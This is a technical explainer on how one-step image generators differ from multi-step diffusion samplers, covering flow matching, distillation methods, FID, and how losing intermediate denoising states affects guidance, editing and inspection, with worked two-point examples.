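# One-step image generators and the loss of intermediate denoising states: what it costs for interpretability and control

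## Denoising in steps, and three things called an intermediate state

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images out of random noise. A program starts with an array of random numbers, runs the network on it, removes a little of the noise, and repeats this a few dozen times until a picture remains. Many text-to-image systems work this way, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. A one-step generator makes an image in a single run of the network. It is much faster, but it doesn't produce the half-finished pictures that a diffusion model produces along the way.

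People look at those half-finished pictures to get an early idea of the final image, and many steering methods work by changing them. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of pictures as a natural axis for intervention and control, and traces image editing, guidance (nudging each step towards a goal) and several other techniques back to it. How much of this a one-step generator gives up depends on what "intermediate state" means. The phrase can refer to at least three different things, which take a little mathematics to tell apart.

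### Learning to undo noise

Training starts from real images. The training program draws an image x_0 from the data, fills an array ε of the same size with independent Gaussian random numbers, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. (Some papers count time the other way.) The network receives x_t and t and must output the velocity, the rate at which the mixture changes as t grows. For this pair the velocity is ε − x_0, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and that target.

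The network cannot get this right, and much follows from that. Many different pairs of image and noise give the same x_t, as Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, point out, and the network receives only the mixture. Under a squared error the best possible output is the average over all the pairs that fit:

v(x_t, t) = E[ε − x_0 | x_t]

At t = 1 the input carries no information about the image, so the network's best prediction is the mean of the data. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues reasoned that middle times are therefore harder, and sampled them more often in training. A variant of this approach performed best on average among the 61 training formulations they compared.

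This recipe is called flow matching. Older diffusion models mix image and noise with other weights and often predict the noise instead of the velocity. The two methods are more alike than their terms suggest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the main mathematical accounts all reduce to a velocity field that changes with time and carries noise to data. The term "diffusion model" commonly covers both methods.

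Most large systems add noise to latent images rather than to pixels. A latent image is a smaller array that a separately trained autoencoder produces by compressing an image. The generator works only on latents, and a decoder turns the last one into pixels. A text encoder, which is a language model, converts the prompt into a list of vectors that the generator takes as input along with x_t and t. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes the same three parts, encoder, generator and decoder, for current text-to-image models. Everything below about an image x also applies to a latent.

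### From noise to image

To make a new picture, the sampler (the program that calls the network) draws noise x_1 = ε and follows the velocity backwards in time, from t = 1 to t = 0:

dx_t / dt = v(x_t, t)

No randomness enters after the start, so the noise and the prompt together fix the picture. A computer can only follow the equation in finite steps, and the simplest method, Euler's, takes straight ones. From time t to a less noisy time r it computes

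x_r = x_t − (t − r) v(x_t, t)

The states a sampler passes through form the denoising trajectory. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at every step. According to the blog post *The paradox of diffusion distillation*, this noise mainly keeps the network's errors from accumulating.

Compute is usually measured in network evaluations, each a full pass through the generator. FLUX Dev takes 50 steps by default, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). The number of evaluations can differ from the number of steps. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counts 200 evaluations for 50 steps of the image model JiT-L, because the model's solver calls the network twice per step and guidance doubles that number.

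Sampling takes many steps because the trajectory curves, and a long straight step would leave it. Each training pair lies on a straight line between an image and a piece of noise, but the velocity at any point is an average over many such lines, and this average changes direction as the state moves. Geng and colleagues stress that the exact velocity field also produces curved trajectories, so even a perfect network would have them.

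### State, estimate, hidden state

The sampler's intermediate state is x_t, the partly denoised array that the program holds between two network evaluations. It is visibly noisy for most of the run. Whoever runs the sampler can read or overwrite it with ordinary code, without accessing the network's internals. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pipeline callbacks* explains how to attach a function that runs after each denoising step. The function can save the array, or latents, as a picture, alter it, or stop the run. Any alteration carries through to the later steps. *CLaW* (2026), a watermarking method, adds its hidden signal to the latents at this point, without changing the network's layers or weights.

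The clean-image estimate is something one calculates from the state. For a single training pair, x_t − t(ε − x_0) gives back x_0 exactly. Put the network's averaged velocity in place of ε − x_0 and the result is an average as well:

x̂_0 = x_t − t v(x_t, t) = E[x_0 | x_t]

If the velocity is exact, this is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each one is. A real network comes close to that mean. The estimate is available from the first evaluation and takes almost no computation beyond decoding. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) decodes it partway through a run to measure what colour an object is taking on.

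It is tempting to treat the estimate as the thing the sampler is working on. It isn't. Rewriting the Euler step shows how the two relate:

x_r = (r/t) x_t + (1 − r/t) x̂_0

Each step blends the current state with the current estimate. With 50 equal steps, the first step moves the state 2 percent of the way towards the estimate, and the network then produces a new estimate. Changing an estimate therefore has an effect only if the sampler computes the next state from the changed version, which doesn't happen when someone just paints over a preview.

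Hidden states are the arrays of activations that each layer of a generator passes to the next within a single network evaluation. The network computes a new set of them in each of the 50 evaluations. These arrays are not images, though some can be turned into images with additional tools. Reading or changing them requires the weights and code that can access the activations between layers while the network runs, so access to the sampler alone is not enough.

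Customers of a hosted service usually have less than either. OpenAI's image API can send partial images while the final one is still being generated. Customers can look at these images, but they would need access to the sampler to change the state behind them.

A one-step generator turns noise into an image in a single network evaluation, so there is no intermediate x_t to overwrite and no series of estimates to watch. The network still has hidden states, as any deep network does, so the claim that "one-step models have no intermediate states" is true only of the sampling process.

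### A data set with two points

The differences show up most clearly in a case small enough to calculate by hand. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, use a data set in which each "image" is one number, either −1 or +1, with equal chance. Think of a single pixel that is black or white. They mix in the noise with a different schedule, but the linear mixture works just as well. Bayes' rule puts the odds of +1 against −1 at exp(2(1 − t)x_t/t²), and so the clean-image estimate is

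x̂_0 = tanh((1 − t) x_t / t²)

Suppose the sampler is at t = 0.5 with x_t = 0.3. The estimate is tanh(0.6), or about 0.54. This is a weighted average, 77 percent of +1 and 23 percent of −1, and no data point has that value. The velocity is (0.3 − 0.54)/0.5, or about −0.47. Time decreases during sampling, so a negative velocity increases x_t.

This run is certain to end at +1. By symmetry the velocity at x = 0 is zero, so a trajectory that starts at 0 stays there. Trajectories of such an equation cannot cross, so every state above 0 stays above 0 and ends at +1. The 77 percent describes the noising process, in which 77 percent of the pairs of data and noise that land on 0.3 at t = 0.5 began at +1. The deterministic sampler reproduces the right population at each time (half the noise starts above 0, and half the results are +1), but it does not preserve which noise went with which data point.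 From the same state, a sampler that adds the right amount of fresh noise would reach +1 in 77 percent of runs.

In a deterministic run, a preview can look blurry or undecided even though the outcome is already settled. In the two-point case, the sign of the starting noise determines the outcome at t = 1, when the estimate is still 0 for every possible start. With a sampler that keeps adding noise, the early state does not yet determine the outcome. Raya and Ambrogioni find that the outcome then depends almost entirely on the random fluctuations around a critical time, when the middle position stops being stable. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) matches this turning point to the one in a standard physical model of magnetism, where a material becomes magnetized in one direction as it cools.

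Here is a whole run in four equal Euler steps, starting from noise of 0.37.

| Time t | State x_t | Clean-image estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | (finished) |

The state first moves towards 0 and then away from it, and for states close to 0 the turn comes at t ≈ 0.62. At t = 0.25 the state is at 0.32, close to where it began, but the estimate has gone from complete uncertainty to near certainty, a change that can't be seen from the state alone. Because the steps are coarse, this run is at 0.23 at t = 0.5, while the exact trajectory from 0.37 passes through 0.30. The run still reaches the right data point.

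### One plain step, and what blur is

With fewer steps, the sample does not reach a data point. Two steps from the same start end at 0.35. One step ends at 0 from any start, because at t = 1 the estimate is tanh(0) = 0, so the velocity equals x_1 and the step gives x_1 − x_1 = 0. Zero is the average of the two data points but never occurs in the data.

In images, that average is blurry. The photographs that fit a prompt have edges in different places, so averaging them pixel by pixel smears the edges and cancels out fine texture. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* gives the same explanation for why a big step from a very noisy input yields a blurry picture. *SplitMeanFlow* (2025) explains that a single Euler step treats the velocity at t = 1 as the average velocity over the whole path, although the two are very different on a curved path.

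The standard yardstick for how far such outputs are from real images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. One feeds a large set of generated images, typically 50,000, and a set of real ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the features it computes. FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of features:

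FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Lower scores are better, and the score applies to a population of images, not to a single picture. Heusel and colleagues checked that it rises steadily as images get blurrier or noisier, so it is a reasonable measure of the failure discussed here. Small differences between low scores are less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that real photographs held out from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, score 1.68 against the training photographs. Several generators now score lower than that, yet people in a preference test still chose the real photographs more often than the best generator's output. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for training that lowers the distance under one fixed set of features but leaves mismatches that those features miss.

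Generating an image in one plain step clearly gives much worse results. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 2.59 for JiT-L with its normal 200 evaluations and 291.59 when they ran the same network once, from pure noise, and used its clean-image estimate. They then trained the network further to minimize Fréchet distances in three feature spaces, until its single output looked like an image. Its FID with one evaluation was now 0.85. That score overstates the quality of the images, because Inception's features were part of the training objective. But a broader index over six feature extractors, three of which were not used in training, also improved, from 10.73 for the original 50-step sampler to 3.29. A network of this size can therefore make a sharp image in a single pass. The original network failed to do so because its training target had taught it to output an average.

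## How one-step generators are made, and which intermediate times each can still visit

To get a sharp image from a single evaluation, developers have to give the network a different training target. Some methods train the network to jump along the denoising trajectory, either to its end or to a point on the way. Others ignore the trajectory and require only that the finished images, as a group, match the target distribution. The choice of target determines which half-noisy states the trained network can work with, and therefore how much of the trajectory is lost.

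### The flow map

From a given state x_t, a deterministic sampler can follow only one path. The flow map Φ gives the state on that path at a less noisy time r:

Φ(x_t, t, r) = x_t − ∫_r^t v(x_s, s) ds

A one-step generator that follows the trajectory has to compute Φ(ε, 1, 0) in one step. In the two-point data set, this map sends positive noise to +1 and negative noise to −1.

Flow maps also compose. For any time s between t and r,

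Φ(Φ(x_t, t, s), s, r) = Φ(x_t, t, r), and Φ(x_t, t, t) = x_t

Noise of 0.37 passes through 0.30 at t = 0.5 and ends at +1, and jumping straight from 0.37 to the end also gives +1. Lai and colleagues call this the semigroup property, and it holds because the starting point fixes the rest of the path. Nobody has a formula for Φ on real images, but a training program can check whether one long jump agrees with two shorter ones and correct the network when it doesn't. Several of the methods below use versions of this check.

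### Halving the number of steps

The most direct approach is to run the slow model (the teacher) from many noise samples, store its images, and train a fast model (the student) to reproduce them:

L = E‖G(ε) − teacher's image from ε‖²

Each training example then requires a complete sampling run. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* explains that this is why developers usually have to generate the whole training set in advance.

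Salimans and Ho (2022), in *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*, found a cheaper way. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. The training program adds noise to a real image to get x_t and runs the teacher for two steps, from t to s and from s to r. The student must reach the same x_r in one step. Since the student outputs a clean-image estimate, its target is the estimate that would make a single Euler step land on x_r:

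x̃ = (x_r − (r/t) x_t) / (1 − r/t)

L = E[w(t) ‖x̂_student(x_t, t) − x̃‖²]

Here w(t) is the weight given to each time t. Once the student has learned this, it becomes the teacher, and a new student halves the number of steps again. Thirteen rounds would reduce 8,192 steps to one. Salimans and Ho reduced samplers of that length to four steps with little visible loss of quality, and the procedure took no longer than training the original model.

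The student's images are sharp because the teacher's two steps from x_t always lead to the same result, so the student's target is no longer an average. In the four-step run from 0.37 in the two-point data set, the original network's estimate at t = 1 is 0. At the same point, the target is about 0.08 for a two-step student and 1.00 for a one-step student.

Predicting noise causes a problem when a model samples in very few steps. Many older diffusion models predict the noise and then compute the image as (x_t − t ε̂)/(1 − t), which divides by zero at t = 1. With many steps, later ones can repair early errors, but a one-step student works only at t = 1. Salimans and Ho therefore had the network predict the image itself, or a combination of image and noise.

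Each student trains only at the times on its own grid. A four-step student with equal steps trains at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The one-step student trains only at t = 1, so it is never trained on intermediate states, even though it inherits a time input from its teacher. A developer who also keeps the four-step student from two rounds earlier still has a model with three intermediate states to inspect.

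### Consistency models

Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, trained a network f to jump to the end of the trajectory from anywhere on it:

f(x_t, t) = Φ(x_t, t, 0)

Two states on the same trajectory have the same endpoint, so f must give the same output for both: f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s). This requirement isn't enough by itself. A network that produced the same grey square for every input would meet it perfectly. The boundary condition rules that out:

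f(x, 0) = x

An image with no noise in it must come back unchanged. Song and colleagues build the condition into the network by writing f(x_t, t) = c_skip(t) x_t + c_out(t) F(x_t, t), where F is a free-form network, c_skip is 1 at the clean end and c_out is 0 there. (In practice they stop at a tiny positive time, for numerical reasons.)

For training, the program takes a noised image x_t, has the teacher make one small step to a slightly cleaner state x̂_s, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs:

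L = E[λ(t) d(f_θ(x_t, t), f_θ⁻(x̂_s, s))]

λ(t) is a weight and d a measure of distance between images. θ⁻ is a running average of the network's past weights, which the program holds fixed while it computes the update. Near t = 0 the boundary condition makes the output right almost automatically. Each small step then carries the right answer to slightly noisier times, until it reaches pure noise. The teacher never has to complete a run.

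Without a teacher, the program makes the cleaner state by mixing the same image and noise at time s. This state is generally not on the trajectory through x_t, because the trajectory follows an average over many image-noise pairs. But the error mostly cancels over the training set. Lai and colleagues prove that the losses with and without a teacher differ only by a term of order (t − s)².

A consistency model and a diffusion model return different outputs for the same inputs. In the two-point case with x_t = 0.3 at t = 0.5, the diffusion model estimates 0.54, while an exact consistency model returns 1.

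### Several steps from a model that always jumps to the end

A consistency model can also run more than once. This takes some care, because its output is always a finished image and never a partly denoised one. Song and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw noise ε and compute a first image, x = f(ε, 1).
2. Choose a time τ below 1, draw fresh noise ε′, and mix: x_τ = (1 − τ) x + τ ε′.
3. Compute a second image, f(x_τ, τ). To continue, go back to step 2 with a smaller τ.

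In their experiments on 64-pixel ImageNet images, a second evaluation lowered the FID from 6.20 to 4.70. Others have since beaten both scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Of Consistency Model With Multistep Sampling Under General Data Assumptions*, offer some theory for the gain from extra steps. They bound the distance between the generated population and the real one when the network is only approximately self-consistent, and show how extra steps help under two common noise schedules. If f were exact, the first image would already be a perfect sample, and later steps would only replace it with another.

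The states x_τ do not lie on the trajectory that began at ε, which has exactly one state at time τ, independent of the fresh noise. In the two-point case, the first jump from 0.37 gives +1. The original trajectory is at 0.30 when t = 0.5, but the mixed state is 0.5 + 0.5 ε′, which varies widely with the fresh noise ε′. In about 16 percent of runs it falls below zero, and the second jump then gives −1. The population is still correctly split between half +1 and half −1, but in those runs the individual result has changed from +1 to −1. So the first image from a consistency model is sharper than a diffusion preview, but it doesn't reliably predict the final image.

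An alternative is to keep the old noise and move in a straight line towards the predicted image, as an Euler step does. From 0.37 this would give 0.685 at t = 0.5, which isn't on the trajectory either. No starting noise would lead to a state between −0.5 and 0.5, although 48 percent of properly noised data lie there at that time. Adding fresh noise avoids this mismatch by giving the network inputs like those it saw in training.

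These intermediate states may be off the trajectory, but a user can still change them. Song and colleagues fill in missing parts of an image by putting the known content back between evaluations.

### Networks that take two times

A consistency model cannot compute where the trajectory will be at t = 0.5. For that, the network needs a second time as input. Lai and colleagues credit consistency trajectory models with being the first to learn the flow map between arbitrary times. These models write it as

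G(x_t, t, r) = (r/t) x_t + (1 − r/t) g(x_t, t, r)

This is the Euler blend with a learned function g in place of the clean-image estimate. Training uses the composition rule directly. The teacher goes from t to an intermediate time s, the network goes from s to r, and the network learns to reach the same point by jumping directly from t to r.

MeanFlow, the method of Geng and colleagues, learns an average velocity:

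u(x_t, t, r) = (1/(t − r)) ∫_r^t v(x_s, s) ds

Φ(x_t, t, r) = x_t − (t − r) u(x_t, t, r)

In the two-point case, the average velocity over the whole run from 0.37 is 0.37 − 1 = −0.63, and a single step with it ends at +1, where a plain Euler step ended at 0. The difficulty is that computing the average from its definition would require the whole trajectory. Geng and colleagues avoid this by multiplying both sides of the definition by (t − r) and differentiating along the trajectory with respect to t, which gives the MeanFlow identity:

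u(x_t, t, r) = v(x_t, t) − (t − r) du/dt

The integral has disappeared. What remains is the velocity at one point and the rate at which the network's own output changes along the path, du/dt = v ∂u/∂x + ∂u/∂t, which software can compute directly. During training the program puts ε − x_0 in place of v, as in ordinary flow matching:

L = E‖u_θ(x_t, t, r) − sg[(ε − x_0) − (t − r) du_θ/dt]‖²

Here sg means that training treats the bracket as a fixed target when updating the network. When r = t, the correction vanishes and the loss becomes the ordinary flow-matching loss. One MeanFlow network therefore contains an ordinary velocity field, a one-step generator and jumps of every length in between.

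Shortcut models take the current time t and a step size d instead of an end time. The network's output h moves the state from x_t to x_t − d h(x_t, t, d). As Asiimwe and colleagues set out, training requires one double step to match two single ones:

h(x_t, t, 2d) = ½ h(x_t, t, d) + ½ h(x_(t−d), t − d, d)

A flow-matching term in the loss, applied at step size d = 0, sets the training target for the smallest steps. The training is much like progressive distillation, except that the network learns all the step sizes together and acts as its own teacher.

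### Matching the population instead of the path

The methods so far all refer to particular trajectories. Distribution matching distillation, or DMD, doesn't. It compares the generator's images as a population with the teacher's, after adding the same amount of noise to both:

L = E_t[ω(t) KL(p_t^G ‖ p_t)]

Here p_t^G is the distribution of the generator's noised images, p_t is the corresponding distribution for the teacher, and ω(t) is a weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_t^G/p_t) over the generator's images, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Nobody can compute these densities for real images, but the gradient needs only their scores. A score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest:

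∇L = E[ω(t) (score_G(x_t, t) − score_teacher(x_t, t)) ∂G(ε)/∂θ]

The teacher supplies one score, and an extra diffusion model, trained alongside the generator on the generator's output, supplies the other. The difference between the scores is proportional to the difference between the two models' clean-image estimates, so each update moves the generated image away from the extra model's estimate and towards the teacher's. Training alternates between the generator and the extra model, as Fan, Wu and Wu (2025) describe in *A Survey on Pre-Trained Diffusion Model Distillations*. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) updates the extra model four times for each generator update.

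The time t appears in this loss, but only in the comparison. The generator itself can do without it and take nothing but noise.

Adversarial distillation compares populations with a discriminator D, a second network that estimates the probability that an image is real. In the textbook version the two networks work against each other:

min_G max_D E[log D(x_0)] + E[log(1 − D(G(ε)))]

A discriminator can easily tell a blurry average from a photograph, so adversarial training penalizes the generator for producing one. FLUX-schnell, the fast version of FLUX, comes from a variant in which the discriminator classifies noised latents at many different times. SANA-Sprint, another fast text-to-image model, combines this with a consistency loss.

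Drifting models have no time variable. Asiimwe and colleagues use them as a control case because their training constrains only the distribution of finished images and never defines a path from noise to image. The network computes x = f(ε) for a given class label, so no state at t = 0.5 is defined. Its layers also lack the denoising pattern that the researchers found in MeanFlow. In one evaluation on ImageNet, a drifting model with 133 million parameters still scored a better FID than a MeanFlow model of about the same size (1.75 against 6.17).

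### Which noise goes with which image

Methods that match the teacher's output distribution don't constrain which noise produces which output. In the two-point case, a generator that sends positive noise to −1 and negative noise to +1 has zero DMD loss because its output distribution is correct, even though each output is the opposite of the teacher's.

Running the teacher from the same noise can substitute for the student's lost trajectory only if both models turn that noise into the same image. The teacher's intermediate states then fairly show how such an image could have formed; otherwise, they belong to a different image. Progressive distillation and consistency distillation are designed to preserve the teacher's pairing of noise and images, although errors can still break it for some images. DMD and adversarial training don't require this pairing. Students usually start from the teacher's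 weights, which may preserve some of it, and *The paradox of diffusion distillation* reports that DMD also used a loss on a small number of stored noise-image pairs from the teacher.

Some methods deliberately change which noise maps to which image. Rectified flow, for example, retrains a model to straighten its trajectories, and the new trajectories typically connect different noise and images than the old ones did. The straightened model is easier to distill, but its student learns the new pairing.

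According to the same blog post, matching populations also reduces variety. The DMD loss is averaged over the generator's own images, so it heavily penalizes images that are improbable under the teacher but barely penalizes the generator for never making a certain kind of image. Adversarial methods have a similar weakness.

### What each kind of network can still compute

Asiimwe and colleagues sort these methods by the inputs the trained network accepts. For inspection and control, this is more useful than sorting them by loss, as surveys usually do. Fan and colleagues, for example, separate output-based, trajectory-based and adversarial distillation.

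| Input | Typical methods | Result of one evaluation | Access to intermediate times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Direct distillation, plain DMD, drifting models, the last round of progressive distillation | A finished image | None |
| A state at one of N fixed times | Progressive distillation stopped at N steps | The next state on the grid | N − 1 states, close to the teacher's trajectory |
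| A state at any t | Consistency models | The finished image that belongs to this state | Any time, but the sampler has to make each state by adding noise |
| A state at any t, plus an end time r or step size d | Consistency trajectory models, MeanFlow, shortcut models | The state at the chosen end time, or the velocity when the step is zero | Any time, along the trajectory |
| For comparison: a state at any t | Ordinary diffusion models | The velocity, and from it a blurry estimate | Any time, in small steps |

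The networks in the third and fourth rows can run in one step or several, so "one-step" describes how someone runs them. Asiimwe and colleagues ran the same MeanFlow network with one evaluation and with three. They also ran FLUX-schnell, which takes t as an input, in one, two and four steps. A user who wants to see or change an intermediate state of such a model can run a second evaluation.

The name of a method also doesn't determine which intermediate times its generator can visit. Plain DMD belongs in the first row, but *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* trains a DMD generator that lets the user choose up to four steps when sampling. Using more than four steps did not improve FID further.

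A trained network only approximates the flow map, so one long jump and a chain of short jumps from the same noise may end at somewhat different images. When they do, someone inspecting a three-step run is looking at an image that is similar to the one-step image but not identical. Later training can also undo access to intermediate times that an earlier stage provided. When Yang and colleagues turned the diffusion model JiT-L into a one-step generator, they scored only its finished images. The network could previously handle every t, but nothing in the new loss would keep its output at t = 0.5 accurate. Later methods that restore or use access to intermediate times have to train for it.

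### How good one evaluation has become

On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, one-step generators now match or beat the standard multi-step models of a few years ago. *CrossFlow* (2026) reports a one-step FID of 1.62, and 1.72 for iMF-XL/2, an improved MeanFlow model. Two widely used diffusion models, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, score 2.27 and 2.06 with 250 steps. *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (November 2026) reports 1.61 with a generator of 669 million parameters and a decoder of 415 million.

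A few extra steps can still lower FID. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 without training on Fréchet distances. But both scores are already better than that of real photographs, so the gap between 1.6 and 1.1 is not good evidence of a visible difference in quality.

A stricter comparison uses many image-recognition networks instead of one. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) measures distances under fourteen of them, on a scale where real images score 1. The best previously released generator scores about 2.05, and the paper's own one-step model scores 1.30. That model is an existing one-step generator trained further to match real images under ten such networks, so its score overstates its quality to the extent that those ten overlap with the fourteen used for measurement.

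One-step generation doesn't have to reduce variety. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which uses no teacher trajectory or discriminator, covers the small-image data set CIFAR-10 better in one pass than a diffusion sampler does in 100 evaluations. Its ImageNet score is weaker, at 4.16, or 2.56 after a rejection test discards some samples.

All these ImageNet models generate from a class label, such as "lynx" or "barn", a much simpler instruction than a written prompt. Several of the strongest results also come from training based only on finished images, which can raise quality without preserving any use of intermediate times. The drifting model, which never used intermediate times, also scores well.

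## The argument that skipping the trajectory costs inspection and control

FID measures how closely a generator's images, taken together, resemble real ones, not whether anyone can steer the generator towards a particular picture or notice halfway that a run is going wrong. *Distilling Drifting Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) calls it "well recognized" that one-step generation is incompatible with the usual kind of guided sampling, because guidance acts on intermediate predictions and a one-step generator makes none. Asiimwe and colleagues extend this concern to editing and other uses of the trajectory. The full argument needs four premises.

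| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A multi-step sampler exposes its intermediate states. | Multi-step systems whose operators cannot read or change x_t |
| Those states carry usable information before the image is fixed. | Early states that predict the result no better than the prompt alone, or do so only when it is too late to change anything |
| A one-step generator has no equivalent states. | Something inside the single pass that people can read and change in the same way |
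| No other form of access does the same work. | A method that reaches the same goals through the noise, the prompt or further training, at a similar cost |

The easiest premise to accept is that multi-step samplers expose their intermediate states. This is true for anyone who runs the sampler, but not for customers of a hosted service who receive only previews. The premise that one-step generators have no equivalent states holds for generators that accept only noise. It is weaker for consistency models and MeanFlow, which can run again from an intermediate time.

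In a deterministic run, the starting noise at t = 1 already determines the image, so "before the image is fixed" can only mean while a modest change to the state would still change the outcome. In the two-point data set, the exact trajectory from 0.37 passes through 0.30 at t = 0.5 and 0.61 at t = 0.25. Changing the outcome requires pushing the state below 0. Relative to the noise present at each time, that push is 0.37 standard deviations at the start, 0.6 at t = 0.5 and 2.4 at t = 0.25. Experiments are needed to find when composition or style is settled in real samplers.

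Most of the dispute is about whether something else can replace the trajectory, and that depends on what people use it for.

### Guidance with a classifier, and without one

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered a diffusion model with a separate image classifier. They trained the classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate the probability p(c | x_t) that a half-noisy picture shows a given class c. At every step, the program computes how x_t would have to change to raise that probability fastest, and shifts the step in that direction. In terms of the velocity:

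v_guided = v(x_t, t) − w · (t / (1 − t)) · ∇ log p(c | x_t)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t, and w sets the strength. The minus sign is there because sampling runs backwards in time. The same change adds w · t²/(1 − t) · ∇ log p(c | x_t) to the clean-image estimate.

In the two-point case at t = 0.5 and x_t = 0.3, the plain estimate is 0.54. When guiding toward +1, setting w = 1 gives an estimate of exactly 1, the correct average once the label is known. Setting w = 2 gives 1.46, beyond any data point. Dhariwal and Nichol found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces variety.

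An ordinary classifier won't do here, since it has never seen noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also pointed out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it, so good scores from similar classifiers might mean little. The two researchers, who also invented progressive distillation, removed the classifier. During training they deleted the label at random, so that one network learned to predict both with a label and without one (written ∅). The sampler then evaluates the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

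v_guided = v(x_t, t, ∅) + w · (v(x_t, t, c) − v(x_t, t, ∅))

(Their own w is smaller by one.) If both predictions are exact, Bayes' rule makes this identical to classifier guidance, and the two-point case again gives 1.46 at w = 2. With trained networks, the difference between the two predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Classifier-free guidance became the standard method for text-to-image models, with the prompt in place of the label. These formulas were originally written for models that predict noise. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) derives several classical methods within one framework for flow matching, without assuming that the starting noise is Gaussian.

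### Scoring the preview, and starting from a photograph

Many goals are not labels. A developer may have a reward R, such as a network that predicts how much people will like a finished image. Since x_t isn't a finished image, the program scores the clean-image estimate and computes how the score depends on the state:

g_t = ∇ R(x̂_0(x_t, t))

x_r = (ordinary step from x_t) + η_t g_t

Here η_t is a step size, and the gradient runs back through the generator to x_t. This method requires no second network trained on noisy inputs. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same extension from classifiers to general scoring functions trained only on clean images.

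The estimate's weakness is that it is an average. Suppose the reward in the two-point case is 1 − x², which favours grey. Both possible results score 0, but the estimate of 0.54 scores 0.71, so the gradient would push the state towards more blur. Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, where a diffusion model generates robot movements. They guide only the last few denoising steps, where the estimates are more reliable. They also fix the length of each combined random and guided step at √d σ_t, the typical length of Gaussian noise of size σ_t in d dimensions, to keep the state close to those that ordinary sampling would produce.

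At t = 1, an exact model's estimate is the same for every starting noise, so g_t is zero. Reward guidance of this kind therefore has no effect until the state contains some information about the image.

The trajectory also allows editing without a gradient. In SDEdit, one of the editing methods that Asiimwe and colleagues cite, a user adds noise to an existing picture up to some time t and runs the sampler from there, usually with a new prompt. A larger t allows larger changes. In the two-point case, an original picture of −1 becomes +1 in about 0.1 percent of runs from t = 0.25, 16 percent from t = 0.5 and 40 percent from t = 0.8. A generator that accepts only pure noise cannot take a partly noised picture as input.

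### Guidance as feedback

Guidance would be less useful if the program had to compute every correction in advance. Here is the four-step run from 0.37 again, now with classifier-free guidance towards −1 at w = 2. Without guidance, it ended at +1.

| Time t | State x_t | Estimate without label | Correction to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −1.80 |
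| 0.5 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | −0.93 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −1.00 | (finished) | |

The first two corrections are far too large for a single jump, since −2 is not a data point. But they move the state to where the unlabelled estimate matches the goal, so the correction shrinks toward zero. A program that repeated the first correction of −2 at every step, instead of recomputing it, would end at −3.

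The same formula fails when applied to finished images. An exact one-step generator turns 0.37 into +1 without a label and into −1 with the label "−1". Exaggerating that difference with w = 2 gives 1 + 2(−1 − 1) = −3, and no later step can correct the overshoot. Developers can avoid this by training the generator to produce guided images directly, but this builds the guidance into the network beforehand.

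*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes generation in terms of control engineering. A controller senses the current state and chooses a correction, which changes the state that all later corrections act on. The paper treats single-pass generators as the degenerate case with one step.

Researchers disagree about whether standard guidance counts as feedback. *CFG-Ctrl* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a thermostat-like proportional controller, with the difference between the two velocities as the error and w as a fixed multiplier. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke and colleagues, 2025) calls the same method open-loop because w does not depend on the state. The table fits both descriptions, because the correction depends on the state but the rule for computing it is fixed.

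Koulischer and colleagues make w itself respond. They assume that the learned conditional model is a mixture containing a share π of the true conditional distribution and 1 − π of the unconditional one. If q is the probability of the prompt given the current state, divided by its probability beforehand, the strength becomes

w(x_t, t) = q / (q − (1 − π))

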